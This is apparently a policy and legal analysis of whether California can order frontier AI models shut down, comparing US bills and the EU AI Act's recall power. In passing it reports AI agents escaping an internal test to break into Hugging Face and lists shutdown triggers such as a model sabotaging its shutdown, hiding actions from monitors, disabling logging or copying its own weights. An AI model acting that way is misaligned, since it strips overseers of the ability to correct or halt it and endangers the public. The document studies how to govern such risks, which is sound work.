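A company can usually use internet and billing addresses to estimate where its users are. Checking their nationality is harder. Anthropic could not do so reliably in June, when the Commerce Department issued a ban on foreign users of Fable that the Brennan Center (2026) calls "chaotic." But users can hide their location with a virtual private network for a few dollars a month. And if an Ohio firm has built an app on the model, the model's developer may see only that firm's servers, even when the person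 using the app is in Fresno.

Even a perfect block on Californians' access to a model would rarely remove the danger. A chatbot could help someone in Nevada grow a virus that would then spread to California. Agents running in Virginia can attack a water utility in California. Blocking access helps mainly when the harm falls on whoever uses the model, as when a utility's own agents start choosing unsafe pump settings.

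An order covering operations inside California would not reach many of the largest AI data centers, which are in other states, such as Texas. Companies route requests automatically to whichever servers are free, so the work of a halted data center in Santa Clara could move to Texas within minutes. The state could instead forbid staff in San Francisco to operate the model. That might make things worse, because the engineers best able to contain the model would have to stop working on it while it kept running.

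If AI agents escaped or a model was helping with biological weapons, the state would usually need the company to stop every copy it controls. California's courts have authority over companies based in the state, and courts have long been able to order companies under their authority to act elsewhere. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a firm's websites from its search results worldwide because the firm was selling products in violation of court orders. A federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Another state or country might refuse to help California enforce a worldwide shutdown, but California could still fine a company that has its offices and bank accounts in the state.

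### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this also limits what states can do when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly prohibits protectionism. If California halted a Texas company's model but left an equally dangerous one from San Francisco running, the Texas company would have a very strong case against the order.

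The leading modern decision is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the pork producers argued that California was really regulating farms in places like Iowa. All nine Supreme Court justices refused to adopt the producers' proposed rule, which would have struck down almost any state law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

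The pork law precedent helps California most if a shutdown order covers only users in the state. That law applied only to meat sold in California, so farmers could still sell noncompliant pork in Ohio. If an AI company responded to a similarly limited order by switching its model off everywhere, as Anthropic did with Fable, the state could argue that the wider shutdown was the company's choice.

A worldwide order is different because it also stops sales in Ohio. In *Ross*, the majority distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) as a case about a law that directly regulated deals in other states by people with no connection to the state that passed it. A company in San Francisco plainly has a connection to California, but it is less clear whether that is enough. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a state law that gave artists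 5 percent of the price whenever a Californian resold their work. The court held that California could not apply the law to sales outside the state merely because the seller lived in California.

*Ross* may have weakened that decision, but relying on a company's address alone would still be risky for California. The state would have a better argument if agents threatened Californians, or if staff in San Francisco ran the model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not require any victims to be Californian. A shutdown statute should therefore require the official to explain, in a sentence or two, how the model endangers people or property in the state, which would be easy to do for an epidemic.

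### The Pike balancing test

Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court will strike down even a law that treats local and outside businesses alike if the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

*Pike* itself concerned an official's order to a single company. Arizona ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California, which would have required building a packing shed for about $200,000. The state mainly wanted buyers to know that the grower's high-quality melons came from Arizona. The Supreme Court found this interest too slight to justify the expense.

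Preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest, and courts usually defer to states on safety, but they check whether the safety benefit is real. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers after the evidence showed that they were about as safe as the trucks Iowa allowed. If rival models could do whatever had alarmed officials, an AI company could similarly argue that shutting down its model would add little safety.

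The word "local" matters in the *Pike* test. Suppose a ten-day worldwide halt costs $1.85 billion, the earlier estimate for Anthropic, and an epidemic would cost the country $100 billion, a ninth of it in California. If a court counted the benefit to the whole country, the halt would be worth its cost once the chance of an epidemic passed 1.85 percent, but the chance would have to pass about 17 percent if the court counted only the $11 billion of harm in California.

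If the chance of harm were 10 percent, the expected local benefit would be $1.1 billion and the burden would be 1.7 times that. This is probably not "clearly excessive", so the order could still survive. If the chance were 1 percent, the burden would be 17 times the local benefit, and the state would have trouble defending the order, even though the halt would prevent $1 billion of expected harm nationally.

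Judges would not make the comparison this precisely. In *Ross*, three justices doubted that courts could weigh business losses against benefits of such a different kind, although six justices kept the test. Judges would also notice that much of the lost revenue would belong to a California company. A state has more reason to be careful when its own employers and tax revenue would suffer, but that does little to protect users in other states, such as a hospital in Ohio.

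Under *Pike*, courts also ask whether a narrower measure would protect the public equally well. Officials should therefore record why a measure such as blocking the model's agents would not have been enough. A worldwide order against escaped agents would probably survive a court challenge if the state had good evidence of danger to Californians. An order to prevent property damage in another state would be much harder to defend.

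A halt that affects users abroad could also conflict with federal control over foreign trade and diplomacy. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down local taxes on Japanese shipping containers, partly because the country needs to speak with one voice in foreign trade. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), it blocked a California law about Holocaust-era insurance policies because the law interfered with the president's diplomacy. If the president had promised an ally access to Mythos, federal lawyers could make a similar argument against a worldwide halt. California could list itself, the other states and foreign countries separately in each order, so that a judge who objected to the foreign part could suspend only that part.

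### What Washington has done about state AI laws

Congress can settle the interstate-commerce question by authorizing state shutdown orders or by banning them. Under the rule of preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption if a company can't obey both federal and state law, if the state law obstructs a federal purpose, or if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for the states.

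Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety, so most of the federal pressure on states has come from the president. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster (2025), Trump also directed White House advisers to seek a law from Congress preempting state rules. That was an acknowledgment that the order could not preempt them by itself.

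The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that a president cannot eliminate state laws. That is true of an executive order alone, which directs federal officials but doesn't repeal any California law. The lawsuits and the threat to funding could still make a state back down.

In April the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled, so California can't learn much from the case about how a judge would treat a shutdown order.

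Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the federal complaint against Colorado's AI Act didn't mention effects on other states. But the task force's targets, according to the Justice Department memo that set it up, include laws that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce." A worldwide shutdown order would fit that description much better than Colorado's law did.

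The order also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March to publish a list of onerous state laws. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) explains that the department was supposed to tell the task force which of them conflict with federal policy. The department still had not released the list when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case.

In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement saying that federal law would override a law like Colorado's to the extent that the state law "conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through binding regulations if Congress has given them that power, but a policy statement is much weaker. The FTC is also concerned with rules that affect how accurate a model's answers are, so its theory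 would do little to help a company challenge an order to stop escaped agents.

### Attempts in Congress

Congress has come closer to removing the states' power than the president has. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft. It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. California could have argued that an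 order to halt a chatbot in public use did not target development. It would have had more trouble defending an order to stop an internal test like the one where the Hugging Face breach began.

The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower still. As introduced, it would bar new state obligations on AI developers in three areas, which are risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Shutdown orders are not among them. California could therefore keep the power to halt a model but lose the new 48-hour reports and mandatory checks it would depend on to learn of a danger and to find out whether the company's off switch works.

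On 19 November Trahan called for a different approach, "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. California's power would clearly survive if the federal law included no shutdown power. If a federal official could also halt models, but only on stronger evidence, the company might argue that the state's lower standard caused needless shutdowns without protecting anyone. Congress would need to specify who decides whether the state law is more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a broad ban on state rules less likely for now.

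### The unpublished federal framework

The administration also set up voluntary testing of new models through a June 2026 executive order, under which the government gets access to the most advanced models for 30 days. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified process, according to Just Security. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

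The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says they revealed the framework "very partly". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covers.

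*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the process is voluntary "in name only". The think tank, which often criticizes Trump, points to GPT-5.6, whose release OpenAI had limited after the Fable order. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Companies seem to be waiting for permission, but their waiting does not give that permission legal force against a state.

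### If the federal government had cleared the model

Suppose the NSA's testers find nothing alarming in a model, its developer releases it, and California orders it shut down a month later. Federal clearance permits the release but doesn't require it, so the developer can obey both governments by keeping the model off. To win a preemption claim, the developer would have to show that the state had obstructed a federal purpose.

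That argument can succeed when Congress has created the approval process. In 2014, after Massachusetts's governor declared a public health emergency over opioid addiction, the state banned Zohydro, a painkiller that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Despite the governor's emergency powers, a federal judge blocked the ban in *Zogenix v. Patrick* because it would undermine the FDA's decision to make the drug available.

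The FDA approves drugs under a detailed statute and publishes its reasons. The AI framework is voluntary and unpublished, has no such statute behind it, and was created by an order that disclaims any licensing system. A federal lawyer would struggle to argue that California had obstructed a federal approval, because the framework does not officially grant one. This could change quickly if Congress gave an agency the job of approving models.

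Federal clearance would still matter as evidence. If federal experts had tested a month earlier whether the model could help with biological weapons, a judge would want to know what California had found that they had missed. The state might have a good answer, such as a new jailbreak. But the federal results could be classified, so Cal OES might not be able to read them before deciding. An official who has ten minutes should call the federal testers before signing an order.

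### If a federal agency was using it

A model the federal government uses is better protected from a state shutdown order. States can't directly regulate the federal government's operations, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) that Maryland could not require a post office driver to get a state license.

States have more freedom to regulate companies that sell to the government, but that freedom has limits. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the federal appeals court that decided the art-resale case ruled against a California ban on private detention centers. Although the ban applied to a contractor, it would have let California control how the federal government detained immigrants. An order that switched off a model during a military operation would face the same objection.

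OpenAI has a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, which the Center for American Progress lists among its examples of federal pressure on companies. If California ordered OpenAI to stop a model everywhere, the Justice Department could ask a federal judge to suspend the order the same day. The department would probably win an exemption for the military's copies, and it might persuade the judge to suspend the whole order if the state had not separated those copies from the rest. A statute should therefore exempt copies that serve federal agencies and require the company to warn those agencies.

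If the federal government's copies were the dangerous ones, the exemption would prevent California from switching them off. The state could still tell federal officials what it knew, refuse to use the model and protect its own water utilities.

### The case for acting before Congress

Despite warnings, Congress has not given anyone the power to halt an escaped model. Public safety is traditionally a state responsibility, and California's courts can reach most of the companies concerned. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have political opportunities, "if not a moral duty", to protect their citizens. Newsroom America reports that Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

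The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that apply to businesses in general, so suits based on those laws could continue even if Congress barred new AI rules. These may include the suit against OpenAI over what *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls "unsafe experiments". But such suits come too late to stop a breach.

Federal secrecy strengthens the case for a state shutdown power. If an unpublished framework is all that protects the public, nobody outside government can tell whether it would catch AI agents that escape during an internal test. California would have to defend all but the most sensitive evidence in open court. A state could also act if a president protected a favored company, though a governor could do the same.

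### The case for one national authority

A dangerous model threatens every state, and so does a mistaken shutdown. If all 50 states had the power and each had a 2 percent chance of issuing a mistaken worldwide order in a given year, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent.

This assumes that states make mistakes independently, and it overstates the practical risk, because few states are home to a frontier developer. Still, when many officials can each stop a model alone, the most easily alarmed one decides for everybody. State laws might also conflict. If Texas passed a law forbidding AI companies to cut off hospitals without a day's notice, a company might have to break either that law or a California shutdown order.

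The federal government also has classified intelligence, experts on nuclear and biological weapons, and ways to contact allied governments at any hour, which California lacks. A federal order would avoid the interstate-commerce problem and could reach a company in Texas as easily as one in San Francisco.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for a national system that draws on the states' work. Under this plan, which the company calls "reverse federalism", states develop and test rules, then Congress adopts them for the whole country. OpenAI wants the federal law to build on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and to add mandatory testing of the most capable models by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Once this framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier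 safety risks".

That would very likely include California's shutdown power. OpenAI does not propose a federal power to replace it. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments", and if it missed its deadline for testing a model, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI does want companies to face enforceable penalties and liability for severe harm. But if a company refused to stop a dangerous model, OpenAI's plan would leave neither the state nor CAISI able to force a halt.

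OpenAI wrote the plan in June, before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and had an obvious interest in facing one regulator with limited powers. Its point about federal expertise is still sound. The sensible response is to give a federal official the power to halt models, which is closer to what Anthropic proposed eight days later. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that examined OpenAI's proposal.

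The institute's main worry is a period with no working state or federal rules. Congress can displace state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and build up a supply of qualified assessors. The institute cites as a precedent the law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

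Congress could avoid a gap in protection by letting states keep their power to halt models until a federal official has both the authority and enough staff to do so. Even then, California might notice a danger first, because the companies' engineers and many of the first victims live there. A federal law could let a state issue a two-day order and immediately send its evidence to the federal official, who would have those two days to extend, narrow or cancel the order.

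## Comparable powers in Congress and the European Union

California's legislators could draw on existing examples when drafting a shutdown power. Members of Congress have written four proposals that would let federal officials stop or block a dangerous model, and the European Commission has had a related power since 2 August 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the closest to what GovOps recommends. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

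Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself requires the Secretary to determine that a "covered incident" *has occurred*. An incident counts if, outside structured testing, a model does one of these things:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
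- does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

Only one of these triggers requires victims, so the Secretary could often act early even though they are written in the past tense. For example, if agents had switched off logging to copy their weights, the Secretary could act without predicting a catastrophe. But the bill deals badly with the chatbot that coaches people in growing a virus. The chatbot hides nothing and does what its user asked, so the Secretary might have to wait until ten people had died. GovOps might be able to issue an order sooner, because its trigger is an imminent threat.

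The exception for testing is also a problem, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming, a search for flaws by simulated attack, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ended when the models escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company would rely on that phrase. If California copies this list, it should say that an escape from a test counts.

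The power would apply to companies that sell access to a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing, if they had at least $500 million in revenue "from such technology" the year before. Read literally, this could exclude every new model. Fable 5, for example, earned nothing in 2025. A court would probably also count revenue from a company's older models, but a better definition would avoid the dispute.

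An order could require anything proportionate to the incident, from suspending one account to shutting the whole system down. The company would have to save the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then verify, by inspection if necessary.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Five days offline would cost Anthropic up to $925 million at its third-quarter rate of about $185 million a day. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no end date for the order.

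Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That is about 11 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, so a company could pay the maximum and still make more money by leaving its models running. The Attorney General could also sue, and executives who then defied a judge would risk contempt of court. But under the bill, a company would not be penalized for technical defects that it corrects within 30 days. A company might claim that missing a few hundred copies of a model was a technical defect, and 30 days is too long to leave escaped agents running.

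### Three bills for the Commerce Department

The other three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This wording suggests a lower threshold than California's for the size of the harm, since a danger can be serious without threatening 50 people, but "immediate" is at least as strict as California's "imminent".

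By 4 December the outline had become a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start. During that time the Secretary could halt a model but would lack most of the inspectors and standards that would help the Secretary decide when to do so. California would have a similar problem if its shutdown power took effect before GovOps had approved any IVOs.

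Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A model without approval could not go on sale, so officials would not have to find an emergency to block it. Independent verification organizations, rather than government staff, would do the testing.

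The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first in July as H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license verifiers and receive incident reports. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation of the reporting and transparency rules.

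The July text also defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition would resolve the ambiguity in California's trigger in favor of acting early, since a risk can be present long before any attack. Even so, *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, objected that the government would see a lot but "only act on large events".

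Trahan's later revision would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. A company whose model had been blocked could reply that it had broken no rule, and officials would have to defend their judgment of the danger case by case. Case-by-case judgment is normal in an emergency but a poor way to decide on every new release. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

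### What would happen to stronger state laws

None of the three Commerce bills would override a stronger state law. The July version of one of the three, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred some new state rules. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a federal blocking power with an override of state AI laws. California's shutdown power would be much safer from being overridden under the three newer Commerce bills than under that draft.

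The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause on state AI laws, so the ordinary rules of preemption would apply. A company could usually obey both a federal and a state shutdown order by keeping the model off. But the bill also contemplates moving hospitals and other users to an earlier version of a halted model. If the Secretary ordered that move and California ordered every version shut down, the company could not obey both orders.

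The July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sign up to receive the federal incident reports and sue over violations. This would help California if Congress took over incident reporting. But the reports would go to the Attorney General, so a state law should require that office to pass them to Cal OES immediately.

All these bills will lapse and have to start again if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and foreign rules up to June, found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That pattern may not hold, because most of the year's break-ins came to light after June, but California would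 be unwise to wait for Congress.

Federal law could also make a halt harder. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. That would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public support for letting the government block unsafe models.

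### The European Commission's power

The European Union's power is already law. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission, the EU's executive, request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office does the technical work.

The Commission may act where it is "necessary and appropriate". Before it can request measures to reduce a risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. Article 93 attaches no such condition to a recall, although a recall is much harsher. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would still need a good reason to order one.

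A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a danger. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, to run its own evaluation. The Act presumes that a model can pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The company can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. GovOps recommends the same sequence.

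If a company ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. A recall would stop only European sales, so if a fifth of a company's sales were in Europe, the maximum fine would equal about 55 days of the sales it would lose in a recall. For a company of Anthropic's size, this is a much better deterrent than $20 million a day would be, at least for a short halt.

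The Act does not cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission probably could not have stopped the internal test that led to the Hugging Face breach, even if the victim had been in the EU. GovOps's containment levels cover a company's internal use of its models, which makes them better suited to that kind of incident.

### The powers side by side

| Proposal or law | Trigger | Who decides | Measures | Review | Penalty for disobeying | Status |
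|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (GovOps) | Credible reason to expect an imminent catastrophe or major loss of control, if the company cannot or will not act | "The state" | Immediate shutdown | Court, afterwards | Left to a future bill | Recommendation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Anything proportionate, up to shutdown | Secretary within five days of a petition; appeals court | $20 million a day | Introduced in July |
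| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" in the sponsors' release; unacceptable danger for blocking a release | Commerce Secretary | Emergency halt; block on release | — | Civil penalties | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous model | Commerce regulator | Block | — | — | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Developer wants to release an advanced model | Commerce regulator | Refusal of approval | — | — | Introduced in December |
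| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Hearing first unless urgent; EU courts afterwards | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | In force |

A dash marks a detail that Hashim and colleagues' comparison leaves out.

### Approval before release or a halt afterwards

The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until an official approved it, while GovOps's proposal would allow it on the market until an official stopped it. This difference matters most when officials are unsure or too busy to decide, because the model would then stay on the market only under GovOps's proposal.

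Approval before release has the advantage that nobody depends on the model yet, so another week of tests doesn't force a hospital to go back to paper forms. The company can also keep selling its older model, so during a delay it loses only the extra sales the new one would have brought.

Those delays would happen with every release, though, while most models would never receive a shutdown order. If a company released four models a year, each review took 30 days, and each new model would add $20 million a day in sales, the reviews would cost the company $2.4 billion a year. A ten-day halt of everything Anthropic sells would cost up to $1.85 billion, so approval would be more expensive unless such halts happened more than about 1.3 times a year. This comparison leaves out the harm that early tests are meant to prevent.

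Tests before release also miss flaws. Outsiders start trying to break a model as soon as they can use it, and Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters within two days of its release. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company's own staff use a model, but agents can escape during a test, as they did in the Hugging Face breach.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Having a court decide is fairer than leaving the decision to one official, and there is usually time for that before a release, but it would be too slow once agents had escaped.

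California could get some of the benefit of approval by requiring companies to send the state their unredacted safety report five days before a release. The release would go ahead unless an official had grounds for an order. In the example above, the wait would cost $100 million per model instead of $600 million. Five days would be too short to test a model thoroughly, but long enough for an expert to notice alarming results in the company's own tests.

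### A named official or "the state"

The AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act each name a cabinet secretary to give the order, so voters and judges would know who was responsible for a foolish one. California's proposal gives the power to "the state", which could mean several people who each say that somebody else decided. When Fable was halted, outsiders similarly could not tell who had made the decision.

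Consultation is slower. If each of three officials could be reached within an hour nine times out of ten, the chance of reaching all three in that time would be only about 73 percent. California should name one official and require that person to inform the others, without having to wait for them. One person's misjudgment could then halt a model, so quick review by someone else becomes more important.

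Letting a company ask the same official to reconsider an order, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, is a weak safeguard. It could catch a simple error, such as an order that named the wrong model, but the official would probably be reluctant to admit that a mistake had cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. California could allow such requests with a one-day limit if the company could go to court at the same time.

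### Orders with and without an end date

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also sets no end date for a recall. Under an open-ended order, officials can keep the model off by doing nothing, and the company has to persuade them that the danger has passed. If the order expires after two days, officials who want to keep the model off have to show that it is still dangerous.

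Short orders can end at a bad moment. A two-day order issued at 6 p.m. on a Friday expires on Sunday evening, when the engineers may still be looking for the fault and the courts are closed. California could let officials renew an order at any hour by filing a short statement of the current evidence. Writing the statement would take some time away from the emergency, but it should be easy if the danger is real.

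Under the European law, the Commission can also end a case by discussing the problem with a company, accepting its promise to make certain repairs, and making that promise legally binding. In California, a similar arrangement could let a model return to use before every repair was finished, with a penalty if the company broke the promise. But a company that is losing sales every hour may promise almost anything, so the promises, like any other conditions for a restart, should cover only the danger that prompted the order.

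### Provisions California could borrow

The AI Kill Switch Act's list of incidents would give California some of the definite triggers that GovOps's wording lacks. A model that sabotages its own shutdown or gets hold of its weights is dangerous enough to justify a presumption of imminent threat. Hiding an action from a monitor less clearly justifies one. An agent that leaves a failed step out of its progress report has arguably hidden an action, and it would be unfair to halt a product over that. In cases of hiding, the state should also have to show that what the model hid was dangerous.

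California should copy, almost word for word, the duties that follow an order. Inspections, for example, would catch a company that had only pretended to comply. These duties would delay the shutdown only slightly if the company stops the model first. Warnings to users should also wait until the agents have stopped, in case the agents can read them.

California could adopt the July FRONTIER Act's rule that the reporting period starts when a company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, though this would lead to more mistaken reports. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours to report, so California should keep GovOps's shorter deadline.

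The same text would require verifiers to send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes first, even to correct an honest error. A verifier could also lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem. This would help offset verifiers' wish to please their clients, but it would also encourage them to raise doubtful alarms, which could lead to needless shutdowns.

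GovOps's spending test for which companies to cover could use the July text's definition, which counts money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI. Under that bill, a large developer has spent at least $1 billion on these in three years and has had more than $50 million in revenue. The bill would therefore not cover a startup that had spent $1 billion but had nothing to sell. California should leave out the revenue condition. The startup would then have to pay for a shutdown protocol before it had any customers, which seems fair if it can afford $1 billion of AI development.

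The European rule giving companies ten working days to respond would suit corrective-action orders, which are not emergencies. It would delay each repair by two weeks, but a company that had already given its side might be less likely to sue.

For shutdown orders, a daily fine based on the company's revenue would work better than either the American or the European penalty. If each day's fine were twice what the model earned that day, the company would lose money by disobeying, however long it did so. Such a fine could ruin a company that kept its model running for a few hours because it honestly suspected the order was forged, so a judge should be able to reduce the fine.
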